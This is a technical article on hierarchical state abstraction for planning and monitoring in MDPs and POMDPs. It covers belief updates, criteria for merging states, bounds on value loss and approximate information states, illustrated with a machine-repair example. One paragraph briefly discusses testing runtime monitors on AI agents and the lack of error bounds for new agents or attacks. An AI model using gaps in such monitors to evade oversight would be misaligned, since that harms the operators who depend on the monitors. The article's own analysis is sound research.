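# Hierarchical state abstraction for planning and monitoring under partial observability

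## Hidden states, beliefs and the merging of states

Hierarchical state abstraction is a family of methods for controlling or monitoring a system through a smaller model that treats many detailed states as one. Simplifying that model again produces a hierarchy of models from fine to coarse. These methods matter most when the true state is hidden and only noisy signals of it are available, as with a robot unsure which corridor it is in or a machine whose wear isn't visible from outside. Merging states saves computation but introduces error. The main questions are when that error can be provably bounded, and why the bounds often fail or become too loose to be useful when the system learns its model from data.

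The mathematics comes from operations research and control theory. *Approximation Methods for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs)* (Bowyer, 2021) traces it to a dissertation by Alvin Drake at MIT on decoding signals from a noisy channel. Karl Johan Åström worked out the general control problem in 1965, and Smallwood and Sondik later found the form of its exact solution over a finite number of steps. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) connected this work to planning in artificial intelligence.

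### States, actions and values

A Markov decision process (MDP) models a system whose state is visible. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance that the next state is s′. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

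For example, a machine may be new, worn, slightly faulty or badly faulty. At each step its operator either runs it or repairs it. Repair earns nothing and makes the machine new again, whatever its state.

| State | Next state after "run" | Reward for "run" |
|---|---|---|
| New | new 0.9, worn 0.1 | 1 |
| Worn | worn 0.8, slightly faulty 0.2 | 1 |
| Slightly faulty | slightly faulty 0.7, badly faulty 0.3 | 0 |
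| Badly faulty | badly faulty 1 | 0 |

A policy π is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Its value V(s) is the total reward to expect from state s onward, where each further step multiplies the reward by another factor of γ, the discount factor, a number below 1:

V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′)

The discount keeps an infinite sum finite. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the discounted sum also equals the expected undiscounted sum if the process stops after each step with probability 1 − γ.

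With γ = 0.9, the best policy is to run the machine while it is new or worn and repair it as soon as it is faulty. Solving the equation gives a value of 9.58 for a new machine, 9.11 for a worn one and 8.62 for a faulty one of either kind. Repairing a worn machine early would be worth only 0.9 × 9.58, or 8.62, so it is better to wait for the fault.

### When the state is hidden

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the decision maker does not see the state. After each action a, it receives an observation o with probability O(o | s′, a), where s′ is the state the system has just entered. In the machine example, the observation is whether an alarm sounds, which happens with probability 0.8 if the machine is faulty after the step and 0.1 if it is not.

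A policy that looks only at the latest signal does badly, because it takes the same action in every place that looks the same. The decision maker needs memory, and the exact form of that memory is the belief: the probability b(s) of each hidden state, given all actions and observations so far. Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into the new belief b′ after action a and signal o:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

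The sum uses the transition probabilities to project the old belief forward. The factor O then reweights each state by how likely the signal is in that state. The denominator is the total probability of that signal, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the machine is equally likely to be new or worn. The operator runs it and the alarm sounds.

| State | Belief before | After "run" | Times chance of alarm | New belief |
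|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.045 | 0.26 |
| Worn | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.045 | 0.26 |
| Slightly faulty | 0 | 0.10 | 0.080 | 0.47 |
| Badly faulty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth column adds up to 0.17, so the probability of a fault is 0.08/0.17, or about 0.47. If the alarm had not sounded, it would have been 0.02/0.83, or about 0.02. Even after the alarm, the machine is slightly more likely to be working than faulty, because faults were improbable to begin with.

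The belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that once the decision maker has it, nothing else in the history improves the prediction of the present state or the choice of action. A single best guess is not sufficient. After the alarm, for example, the most likely single state is "slightly faulty", although the machine is probably not faulty at all. Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*, study policies that treat such a guess as the truth, and bound their loss when the guesses are good and the system is smooth. They also describe how these policies go wrong when the agent can pay a fee to learn the true state: a policy that treats its guess as certain will never pay it.

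Problems differ in how much of the belief an agent needs to make a decision. In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent must choose between two doors. Opening one reveals a tiger and brings a penalty of 100, while opening the other brings a reward of 10. The agent can also listen for the tiger, which carries a penalty of 1 and indicates the correct door with probability 0.85. Starting from complete uncertainty, the best long-run policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the necessary lead rises to five. A small counter can replace the belief in this example, but Kaelbling and colleagues note that nobody can tell in advance from the size of a problem how large such a memory must be.

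### The cost of exact planning

A POMDP becomes an ordinary MDP if the belief replaces the state. The reward for an action is then its average over the belief, Σ_s b(s) R(s, a), so running the machine again just after the alarm has an expected reward of 0.53. But beliefs form a continuum, and with only four hidden states they already fill a tetrahedron. Krishnamurthy (2015), in *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, observes that the planning equation as it stands must be evaluated at uncountably many points.

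This problem can be solved exactly over a finite number of steps. A plan for t steps is a tree, with an action at the root and, for each possible signal, a plan for the remaining t − 1 steps. The value of each tree is linear in the belief, so the best achievable value is the maximum of finitely many linear functions. But the number of t-step trees is the number of (t − 1)-step trees, raised to the power of the number of signals, times the number of actions. The machine has two actions and two signals, which gives 2 trees for one step, then 8, 128, 32,768 and, for five steps, more than two billion. Planners prune the trees that are not best for any belief, which often helps a great deal. In the tiger problem, only five of the 27 two-step trees survive. In the worst case, every tree is best for some belief and pruning removes none.

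A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the difficulty. The standard methods take only polynomial time when the state is visible, according to the survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011). Krishnamurthy cites a proof that solving a POMDP is PSPACE-complete, and most theorists believe such problems have no efficient general algorithm. Bozkurt and colleagues cite proofs that finding an approximately optimal policy is also PSPACE-hard. Madani, Condon and Hanks showed in 1999 that the exact problem is undecidable over an infinite horizon. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* extends that result to approximately optimal policies under discounting. This seems too strong, because a finite-horizon computation always ends, though it may be enormous, and Kaelbling and colleagues explain that a long enough finite horizon approximates the discounted value as closely as one likes.

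Just keeping the belief up to date can also take too much computation. A system with n yes-or-no components has 2ⁿ states, and the belief needs a probability for each. Rodriguez, Parr and Koller (1999) described full beliefs as intractable to compute or represent in large problems, and cited work in which an approximate belief stayed fairly close to the true one.

### Merging states into blocks

A state abstraction is a function φ that sends each detailed state, or ground state, to one of a smaller number of abstract states, also called blocks. For the machine, φ sends "new" and "worn" to a block OK, and both kinds of fault to a block FAULT. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, describes how to build a smaller MDP on such blocks. The modeller chooses weights w(s) that add up to 1 within each block, and takes averages:

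R_φ(B, a) = Σ_{s∈B} w(s) R(s, a)

T_φ(B′ | B, a) = Σ_{s∈B} w(s) Σ_{s′∈B′} T(s′ | s, a)

The choice of weights does not affect FAULT, because both of its states earn no reward, stay in the block under "run" and go to new under "repair". The weights do matter for OK, because a new machine cannot become faulty in one step, while a worn one does so with probability 0.2. The probability of moving from OK to FAULT is therefore between 0 and 0.2, depending on the weights, and is 0.1 if they are equal.

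*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that one abstraction is compatible with many abstract MDPs, and gives a small example in which none of them is faithful. In the example, two merged states lead to different successors, so what happens after the merged state depends on how the system arrived there. The same is true of the machine. Suppose an inspector can see only which block it is in. No single number gives the chance that the next run produces a fault, because that chance depends on how many runs there have been since the last repair. It is 0 just after a repair, 0.02 after one run that leaves the machine in OK, and about 0.035 after two. It climbs towards 0.1 as the fault-free runs accumulate and the machine becomes as likely to be worn as new.

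*Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes two alternatives to averaging. An interval MDP keeps a range of probabilities, here 0 to 0.2. A stochastic game lets an opponent choose the detailed state inside the block before the agent picks its action. Neither requires choosing a weight, but the analysis tends to return a range or a worst case rather than a single figure.

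A hierarchy is a list of abstractions, each of which takes the blocks of the previous one as its states. In the machine example, the first abstraction could merge the two faults into FAULT, leaving "new", "worn" and FAULT, and the second could merge "new" and "worn" into OK. Together, they map each of the four ground states to OK or FAULT.

The abstract belief is the probability distribution over blocks. The exact one adds up the belief of the states in each block:

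b_φ(B) = Σ_{s∈B} b(s)

After the alarm, the belief is 0.53 for OK and 0.47 for FAULT. In a hierarchy, each entry in a level's belief is a sum of entries from the level below.

Li, Hammar and Bertsekas (2025), in *Feature-Based Belief Aggregation for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, group states into blocks and plan with the total probability of each block. They call these block probabilities feature beliefs. Their running example is a search for treasure at N sites, each of which may hold one, so the full model has 2ᴺ + 1 states. Grouping the states by which site holds the most valuable treasure left requires only N + 1 blocks, which for 20 sites means 21 blocks instead of 1,048,577 states. To model one step, their method spreads the block probabilities back over the detailed states using fixed weights, applies the exact belief update, sums the result by block and then maps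 it to a finite set of representative beliefs.

Spreading by fixed weights is one source of error. The full belief determines the abstract belief at the same step, but the abstract belief at one step does not in general determine the abstract belief at the next. When a machine that is certainly in OK is run and the alarm sounds, the probability of a fault is 0 if the machine was certainly new, 0.47 if it was equally likely to be new or worn, and 0.67 if it was certainly worn. The abstract belief before the run is the same in all three cases. A tracker that kept only the block probabilities and used equal weights would therefore give 0.47 for a machine fresh from repair, even though the alarm can only be false in that case.

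### Planning and monitoring

Kaelbling and colleagues divide a POMDP agent into a state estimator, which updates the belief, and a policy, which turns the belief into an action. A planner has to construct the policy as well as run the estimator. A runtime monitor watches a running system and raises an alarm or intervenes when the estimated risk passes a threshold, so it needs only the estimator and a much simpler rule. Planning and monitoring are still closely related. Krishnamurthy treats detection as a POMDP in which a decision maker must declare that a hidden process has reached some target state, and is penalized for false alarms, for delay and for each measurement. Under suitable conditions on the model, the best policy with two actions is a threshold on the belief.

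Planning and monitoring nonetheless have different requirements for an abstraction. For planning, the test is value loss, the expected discounted reward lost by following the abstract model's best policy instead of the true best policy. Theorems bound this loss in terms of the abstract model's one-step errors. The model's probabilities may be wrong as long as they lead to the right actions. If the machine's state is visible and γ is 0.9, the two blocks cause no value loss, whatever the weights, because the best action is "run" in every OK state and "repair" in every FAULT state.

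A monitor lacks this tolerance for error because its output is the probability itself. If the threshold is 0.3, a monitor that reports 0.47 when the true probability is 0 will stop a sound machine. The blocks must also match the event the monitor is meant to detect. Merging the two kinds of fault does not make the plan any worse, but it makes the model useless to an operator who wants a warning only when the machine is badly faulty. When the state is hidden, the planner shares much of the monitor's difficulty, because it chooses its actions from a belief and may order a needless repair if that belief is wrong.

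Theorems and experiments support different kinds of claim about these matters. A theorem covers every system that meets its assumptions, and there are theorems for visible states, for compressed histories known as approximate information states, and for how errors in a tracked belief build up or fade. Their weak point is their error terms, which are often worst cases over all states or histories and are hard to establish for a learned model. Experiments with trackers and planners on known models can compare the abstract answer with an exact one, at least when the problem is small, but their results apply only to the tasks tested. When the abstraction is learned from data, a high score shows that it worked on the test problems, not that its worst-case error was small.

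Probes are simple models fitted to the internal activity of a trained network. They can show that a belief is recoverable from that activity, but not whether the network uses it. Tests of runtime monitors on AI agents come closest to measuring what an operator wants to know, which is how many harmful actions the monitor catches and how many false alarms it raises. But nobody has a list of such an agent's hidden states or their transition probabilities, so the tests give detection rates for particular agents and attacks, without a bound on the error for a new agent or attack.

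## Proofs about merging states when the state can be seen

Merging the machine's four states into OK and FAULT causes no value loss when the state is visible, but showing this required solving the full four-state problem, which is the work an abstraction is supposed to save. Theorems about state abstraction therefore assume that the merged states are similar in some way and use that similarity to bound the value loss.

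### Exact criteria

Most of the criteria refer to action values. The optimal action value Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward to expect from taking action a in state s and the best action at every later step:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

| State | Q for "run" | Q for "repair" |
|---|---|---|
| New | 9.58 | 8.62 |
| Worn | 9.11 | 8.62 |
| Slightly faulty | 7.76 | 8.62 |
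| Badly faulty | 7.76 | 8.62 |

In 2006, Li, Walsh and Littman set out five criteria for merging states, from the strictest to the loosest. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise what each one guarantees for planning and for Q-learning, which needs no model. After each step, Q-learning moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards the reward just received plus γ times the highest estimate for the next state. On an abstraction, it keeps one estimate for each block and action.

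| Criterion | What merged states share | Best plan of the abstract model | Q-learning on the blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisimulation (model-irrelevance) | Rewards, and probabilities of moving to each block | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Equal action values for all policies | Action values under every policy | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Equal optimal action values | Q(s, a) for every action | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
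| Equal best action and value | The best action and its Q | Optimal | May not converge, but the actions it ranks highest are optimal |
| Equal best action | The best action only | May be suboptimal | May converge to a suboptimal policy |

A shared best action is not enough to justify merging states, because a planner also has to compare one block with another. Suppose an agent can claim a prize and finish in either of two rooms, and the prize is 10 in one and 1 in the other. Claiming is the best action in both, so the loosest criterion lets us merge them, and with equal weights the merged room is worth 5.5. An agent outside can take 3 immediately or walk to the poorer room. With a discount factor of 0.9, the walk is worth 0.9 × 5.5 = 4.95 in the abstract model, so the agent walks and gets a prize of 1. Requiring the best action to have the same value in both states rules out this merger.

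Under that stricter rule, the values of inferior actions may still differ between states in the same block. A Q-learner's estimates of those values depend on which of the merged states it has been visiting, so they can keep shifting as its behaviour changes. Walsh and colleagues note that the estimates converge if the behaviour is fixed.

Looser criteria allow smaller models. In Walsh and colleagues' example grid world, each state has a position (X, Y), a colour and a counter, and the colour and counter each take d values. One action advances the colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour. If merged states must have the same optimal value for every action, the model has to keep X, Y and the colour, so the number of blocks grows in proportion to d. If they must share only the best action and its value, X and Y are enough. If they must share only the best action, the model keeps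 only X, and planning with it gives a suboptimal policy.

Bisimulation has the practical advantage that an algorithm can check it from the rewards and transition probabilities without solving the problem. The three loosest criteria are defined in terms of the optimal solution. Despite the extra computation, Walsh and colleagues solve small problems to learn which variables can be ignored in larger problems of the same kind.

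The machine's two faulty states meet the strictest criterion. The new and worn states meet only the loosest, because running is worth 9.58 in one and 9.11 in the other. So none of the exact guarantees covers the OK block, even though merging its states does no harm.

### Distances between states

*Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes*, by Even-Dar and Mansour, describes Givan, Dean and Greig's algorithm for finding the coarsest bisimulation. The algorithm first groups states with equal rewards into blocks. It then splits any block whose members have different probabilities of moving to some block, and repeats this until no block needs splitting. In the machine example, the first blocks are OK and FAULT. A worn machine can move to FAULT in one step and a new one cannot, so the algorithm splits OK, which leaves new, worn and FAULT as the three blocks.

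Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004) object in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* that this test is too fragile for models with measured numbers. In their example, four states have a single action and no rewards, and all four are bisimilar. If one of them earns any reward, however small, it needs its own block, and two of the others may then share a block only if they have exactly the same probability of moving to it. Similarly, in the machine example, if running a slightly faulty machine earned 0.001 instead of 0, no two states would be bisimilar, although repair would still be the best response to both faults and no optimal value would change.

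Their remedy is a distance between states that changes smoothly with the model. With their usual choice of weights, it satisfies

d(s, s′) = max_a [ (1 − γ) |R(s, a) − R(s′, a)| + γ K_d(s, s′, a) ]

Here K_d is the Kantorovich distance between the two next-state distributions. It is the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Because d appears on both sides of the formula, the algorithm starts with all distances at zero and applies the formula repeatedly until they converge. Ferns and colleagues prove that d(s, s′) is zero exactly when s and s′ are bisimilar, and that their optimal values differ by at most d(s, s′)/(1 − γ).

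For the machine with γ = 0.9, the distance between new and worn is 0.338, so their values can differ by at most 3.38. The true difference is 0.47. The bound is larger because the distance takes the maximum over actions, so it measures how different the two machines could become under the worst choice of action, which a sensible operator never makes. If nobody ever repaired the machine, a new one would be worth 6.95 and a worn one 3.57, a difference of exactly 3.38.

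Ferns and colleagues compared their bounds with true errors on a 5 × 5 grid, for γ = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The bound on the error in a block's value followed the shape of the true error well, but became looser as γ rose. They also tried a distance that replaces K_d with half the summed difference in block probabilities. It was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute, but at high γ it went abruptly from merging nothing to merging everything.

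Both distances compare states under the same action, so they miss symmetries. In *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*, Taylor, Precup and Panangaden let an action in one state match a different action in another. Their test world is a cross with a reward at the centre and four arms of six cells. Going south on the northern arm is equivalent to going north on the southern one. With this matching, the number of blocks fell quickly to six or seven, close to the natural grouping by distance from the centre. Their distance is never larger than that of Ferns and colleagues, so it bounds differences in value at least as tightly. Some abstractions learned from data use approximations of such distances.

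### Bounds on the value loss

A distance limits how much the values of two states differ, but an operator who follows the abstract model's plan needs a limit on how much value that plan loses. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, prove such a limit for each of four criteria for merging states. Each criterion requires that some quantity differ by at most a tolerance τ between any two states in a block, for every action. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model has n states and m actions.

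| Quantity that must be similar | Value loss is at most |
|---|---|
| Optimal action values Q(s, a) | 2τ / (1 − γ)² |
| Rewards, and the probability of moving to each block | 2τ (1 + γ(n − 1)) / (1 − γ)³ |
| Boltzmann weights, e^Q(s, a) / Σ_b e^Q(s, b) | 2τ (m/(1 − γ) + kτ + k) / (1 − γ)² |
| Shares of total value, Q(s, a) / Σ_b Q(s, b) | 2τ (m/(1 − γ) + k) / (1 − γ)² |

The last two criteria compare the relative merits of actions, but their bounds also assume that the denominators differ by at most kτ for some constant k. This assumption rules out many of the mergers that the criteria alone seem to allow between states whose values differ greatly in size.

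The proof for the first criterion has three steps. First, an abstract action value is an average over states that differ by at most τ, and the model repeats this averaging at each later step, with a discount, so the total error is at most τ + γτ + γ²τ + …, or τ/(1 − γ). Second, the abstract model may overestimate one action by that amount and underestimate the best action by the same amount, so the action with the highest abstract value is at most 2τ/(1 − γ) worse than the best. Third, the agent may lose this much at every step, and summing the discounted losses gives a bound of 2τ/(1 − γ)².

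For the other three criteria, Abel and colleagues show that merged states must have similar action values and then apply the first result. Their argument for the criterion on rewards and transitions has a gap, because they treat all the states in a successor block as equally valuable. The bound still holds, since comparing the two models directly gives a smaller one.

In their experiments, Abel and colleagues solved each problem first and then merged states with similar action values. One problem was a grid of 10 rows and 4 columns in which moving up is always best. Merging each row reduces its 40 states to 10 without losing value. In a random problem with 100 states, no two states had identical action values, so requiring identical values left no states to merge. As the tolerance rose, both the size of the model and the value fell gradually. In a taxi task, the value held steady up to a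 tolerance of about 0.025 and then dropped sharply, because the merged model had lost information that the agent needed to reach its goal.

These experiments used γ = 0.95, for which the first bound is 800τ. No policy can earn more than 20, so the bound is informative only if τ is below 0.025. The agreement with the taxi task is a coincidence, because the bound depends only on γ and τ, so it is the same for problems that tolerate much coarser merging.

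The second bound includes the factor n because the criterion limits the difference for each block separately, and many small differences can add up to a large one. Even-Dar and Mansour construct a problem in which two merged states can each move to many successors. The probabilities of reaching any given block differ by at most 1/n, where n is now arbitrarily large. Yet one state leads to the maximum reward forever and the other to no reward, and the abstract model assigns them the same value. If the tolerance instead applies to the sum of the differences over all blocks, the bound no longer depends on the number of states. The loss is then at most 2τV_max/(1 − γ), where V_max is the largest possible value.

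### The bound and the true loss for the machine

Suppose the operator sees which block the machine is in and follows the best plan of the two-block model with equal weights. The reward error ε is 0 because the states in each block give the same reward. After "run" in OK, the model predicts OK with probability 0.9 and FAULT with probability 0.1. The true probabilities are 1 and 0 for a new machine, and 0.8 and 0.2 for a worn one. In both cases, each predicted probability differs from the true one by 0.1, so the transition error δ, which is the sum of these differences, is 0.2.

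The bound follows from these two numbers:

1. In one step, the model puts at most 0.1 of the probability in the wrong block. Values lie between 0 and 10, so the expected next value is wrong by at most 0.1 × 10 = 1, or 0.9 after discounting.
2. The same error may recur at every later step, which makes the total 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9.
3. The model may overrate its own plan by 9 and underrate the truly best plan by 9, so the loss is at most 18.

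In general, with span(r) for the difference between the largest and smallest reward,

value loss ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ) + γδ · span(r)/(1 − γ)²

which here is 0 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 1/0.01 = 18. Taylor and colleagues give an equivalent expression, though they state it as a limit on the gap between a plan's abstract value and its true value.

A bound of 18 excludes nothing, because the machine earns at most 1 per step and no policy can be worth more than 10. The actual loss comes from solving the two-block model:

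V(OK) = 1 + 0.9 × [0.9 V(OK) + 0.1 V(FAULT)]

V(FAULT) = 0.9 V(OK)

The solution is 9.17 for OK and 8.26 for FAULT, and the best policy is to run in OK and repair in FAULT. This policy is also the best one in the full model, so the loss is 0.

| Bound | Error entered | Limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Abel and colleagues, similar rewards and transitions | τ = 0.2, four states | 1,480 |
| Abel and colleagues, similar action values | τ = 0.47 | 93 |
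| Even-Dar and Mansour | τ = 0.2 | 40 |
| Separate reward and transition errors | ε = 0, δ = 0.2 | 18 |
| The same, with the abstract model's own range of values | ε = 0, δ = 0.2 | 1.65 |
| True loss | | 0 |

The fifth row uses a theorem about approximate information states to replace the worst possible difference of 10 with the difference between the abstract values, 0.92. Most of the excess came from using the worst possible difference. The model is wrong about how often a machine fails, but a failure loses less than one unit of reward because the operator can repair the machine at the next step. The remaining 1.65 arises because the bound counts every error in value as a possible loss, while an error reduces reward only if it changes which action looks best.

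A useless bound therefore shows only that these error figures are compatible with a bad abstraction, not that the abstraction is bad. An engineer who rejected every abstraction with a bound above 10 would throw this one away. To justify keeping it, the engineer would need other evidence, such as a simulation of the plan on the full model.

### Why the worst case is real

It might seem that a cleverer proof could remove the factor 1/(1 − γ)². Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, show that the corresponding growth is unavoidable for tasks with a fixed number of steps H. They let η_R and η_P be the largest differences in reward and in summed block probabilities between two states of the same block. Up to a constant factor, the loss per episode is at most

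H η_R + ½ H² η_P

For any H of at least 4 and any small enough η_P, they then construct a problem in which every agent that sees only the blocks loses at least 1/32 of this quantity.

The problem has four states: a start, a goal that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and two states A and B that share a block. Only the first of two actions can reach the goal from A, and only the second can from B. An agent that fails to reach the goal lands in A or B with equal probability. Its observations are equally likely in either state, so memory doesn't help. It picks the right action half the time, so its chance of reaching the goal at each step is half that of an agent that can tell A from B. Each delay also loses all the rewards that would have followed, so the loss grows with the square of H.

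A discounted version of this problem can have the same ε, δ and γ as the machine. If the right action reaches the goal with probability 0.2 and γ = 0.9, then with equal weights ε is 0, δ is 0.2 and the bound is again 18. When the agent is equally likely to start in A or B, its expected return is 6.43 if it can distinguish them and 4.74 if it cannot, a loss of 1.69. The machine has no loss, because new and worn have the same best action, while A and B have opposite ones. Neither ε nor δ measures this difference.

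Kandemir and Çelikok show that, in the worst case, a learner confined to the blocks incurs such a loss in every episode, however much data it collects. A learner that uses the full states may do worse at first, because it has more to learn, but it eventually does better. They also prove that an agent can get stuck with a bad abstraction if it chooses among candidates by how well each one predicts its own blocks. An abstraction that merges states with different best actions may predict its blocks very well, and the data the agent collects while using it never reveal the mistake.

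### The difficulty of finding a small abstraction

The splitting algorithm finds the smallest exact abstraction in polynomial time. Even-Dar and Mansour prove that finding the smallest abstraction within a chosen tolerance is NP-hard, even with a full model. An efficient general algorithm for this problem would also give efficient algorithms for a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

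The proof turns a clustering problem into an MDP. The problem is to decide whether a set of points can be divided into K groups so that no two points in a group are more than τ apart. Each point becomes a state, and each coordinate becomes an action whose reward is the value of that coordinate. Every action leads to a uniformly random state, so the transitions are the same everywhere and only the rewards restrict which states may share a block. An abstraction with K blocks exists exactly when the points fit into K groups, which is already known to be NP-hard to decide.

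Approximate merging is harder than exact merging because closeness, unlike exact equality, is not transitive. If A is within τ of B and B is within τ of C, A may be 2τ from C. B must then be grouped with either A or C, and the best choice can depend on all the other states. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* avoids this problem by considering only transitive criteria, and reports that the best abstraction under such criteria can be computed efficiently. One such criterion rounds every action value to the nearest tenth and merges states with identical results, but it puts values of 0.449 and 0.451 in different blocks.

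Even-Dar and Mansour also give an approximation algorithm, but its guarantee is weak. The algorithm links pairs of states that might belong together and treats each connected group as a block. For a model with a million states, it returns either an abstraction no larger than the smallest adequate one, with errors up to 1,000 times the tolerance, or the original model, which can be up to 2,000 times larger than necessary.

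### Adding errors across a hierarchy

In a hierarchy, each model approximates the one below it. Suppose the first abstract model has errors ε₁ and δ₁ relative to the full model, and a second, coarser model has errors ε₂ and δ₂ relative to the first. The second model's errors relative to the full model are then at most ε₁ + ε₂ and δ₁ + δ₂.

For rewards, this follows from the triangle inequality. For transitions, the two models have different blocks, so the first model's error must be measured on the coarser blocks. Merging two fine blocks adds their differences in probability before the absolute value is taken, so the differences may cancel, but the total error cannot grow. The first model's error is therefore no larger on the coarser blocks, and the triangle inequality applies again. Even-Dar and Mansour use both steps to analyze their algorithm.

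The machine's hierarchy first merges the two faults, which adds no error, and then merges new and worn, which adds 0.2. The total is 0.2, the same as for merging both pairs at once. The bound on the value loss is proportional to the errors, so it also adds up across levels rather than multiplying. With a transition error of 0.02 at each level, no reward error, γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound would be 1.8 after the first level and 18 after the tenth. It would pass 10, the most any policy could earn, at the sixth level.

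## Proofs about compressing the history when the state is hidden

An agent that sees only blocks is in the same position as one with poor sensors. *Markovian State and Action Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Bai, Srivastava and Russell, 2017) shows that merging the states of a fully visible MDP produces a POMDP, in which the detailed states are hidden and the current block is the observation. The machine's inspector, who could see only OK or FAULT, faced such a POMDP. A guarantee for such an agent has to cover its histories, meaning everything it has done and observed, not just its current block.

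### Keeping a belief inside the block

An abstract MDP with fixed weights replaces the belief about the states inside a block with a constant. Bai and colleagues keep the belief and plan with it. Their bound uses an error e, defined so that every block has some action whose value is within e of the best in all of the block's states. The agent knows its present state and uses the blocks only to look H steps ahead. The action it chooses is then worse than the best one by at most

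2γe(1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ)

When e is 0, merged states need to share only a best action. This is the loosest of the five criteria for merging visible states, and it was not enough for an abstract MDP. In the example with two prize rooms, an agent with a belief can tell which room it is walking to, so it does not overrate the poorer one. The machine also has e = 0, so this bound correctly gives a loss of 0, whereas the general bound from one-step errors gave 18.

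The drawback is that computing e requires the optimal action values of the full problem. The planner must also still simulate detailed states, but it branches less because it has to distinguish fewer outcomes after each action.

Bai and colleagues tested this on grid maps with four or eight rooms, treating each room as a block. A robot could move in eight directions, but with probability 0.2 it made a random move. Merging cells into rooms cut the possible outcomes of each action from as many as eight to two. All the planners estimated action values by simulating possible futures. Planning with a belief over the cells did at least as well as planning on the cells directly, while a planner that knew only the current room and had no memory did worst. A version that also planned in whole trips between neighbouring rooms beat the cell-level planner by orders of magnitude, so most of the improvement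 came from the longer actions.

### Histories with the same future

When the agent never sees the state, compressing the history requires knowing which histories the agent can treat as the same. In *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Castro, Panangaden and Precup compare two equivalence relations. Bisimulation matches states step by step, while trace equivalence matches states that give the same probabilities for every sequence of observations, whatever sequence of actions the agent carries out. They show that how the two relate depends on how much is hidden and in what way.

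A coin game shows how trace equivalence differs from bisimilarity. In one version, somebody tosses the coin and covers it before the player bets, and in the other, they toss it after the bet. Any bet wins half the time in both versions, so they are trace equivalent. They are not bisimilar, because in the first version the coin is already heads or tails when the player bets. A player who could see the hidden state would win every time in the first version and half the time in the second. For a player who cannot see it, merging the two versions loses nothing, so bisimulation is stricter than necessary.

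Hidden states can also make merging harder. The machine's two faults are bisimilar, and the alarm is equally likely to sound for both, so a belief over new, worn and FAULT is as good as the full one. Now suppose the alarm sounds with probability 0.6 for a slight fault and 1 for a bad one. If a machine is equally likely to be new or faulty, and the alarm sounds after it runs, the probability of a fault is 0.88 if the possible fault was slight and 0.91 if it was bad. The rewards and the transitions between blocks are the same as before, but the current belief over blocks is no longer enough to compute the next one.

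An MDP homomorphism can match an action in one state to a different action in another. Wolfe extended homomorphisms to POMDPs, where they can match observations too. In the tiger problem, for example, being 85% sure the tiger is on the left is equivalent to being 85% sure it is on the right, provided the two doors and the two sounds are also swapped. A planner therefore needs to solve for only half of the beliefs.

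### Information states

These equivalences refer to whole futures, which makes them hard to check. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, use conditions that look only one step ahead. Let h be the history and z = σ(h) a summary of it. The summary is an information state if, for every history and action,

1. z predicts the expected reward as well as h does, and
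2. z predicts the next summary as well as h does.

A planner can then treat z as the state of an ordinary MDP, and the best policy for that MDP is optimal among all policies that use the full history. The summary does not have to reveal the hidden state or predict the next observation. For example, if a robot's camera shows a flickering television that is irrelevant to its task, an information state can leave the television out. A stricter sufficient condition is that the summary predicts every observation and that its new value is computable from its old value, the action and the new observation.

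The whole history is always an information state, though a useless one, and the belief is another. Some problems have much smaller ones. Subramanian and colleagues describe a machine whose condition is known only after an inspection. The condition found at the last inspection and the time since then together form an information state. Unlike a belief, this summary can be computed without knowing how fast the machine wears.

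Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, give a fixed window of recent observations and actions as the most common summary that fails the test. Suppose the machine's inspector remembers only the last K steps, all of them fault-free runs. The chance of a fault on the next run still depends on how many runs came before the window. The window is therefore only approximately sufficient, and the planner needs to know how much worse the approximation can make its plan.

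### The theorem on approximate information states

An approximate information state (AIS) consists of a summary z = σ(h), a reward model r̂ and a transition model P̂. For every history h and action a, it must satisfy

|E[reward | h, a] − r̂(z, a)| ≤ ε

D( P(next summary | h, a), P̂(next summary | z, a) ) ≤ δ

Here D is some distance between probability distributions. The planner solves the small model exactly and obtains values V̂ and action values Q̂. Let ρ be the most that the expected value of V̂ can change per unit of D. For total variation distance, ρ is half the difference between the largest and smallest values of V̂.

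For a task with T steps and no discounting, Subramanian and colleagues define a sequence of error limits that starts after the last step and works backwards:

α_{T+1} = 0, α_t = ε + ρ_{t+1} δ + α_{t+1}

They prove that the model's action values at step t are within α_t of the true ones after any history and that the model's best policy loses at most 2α_t.

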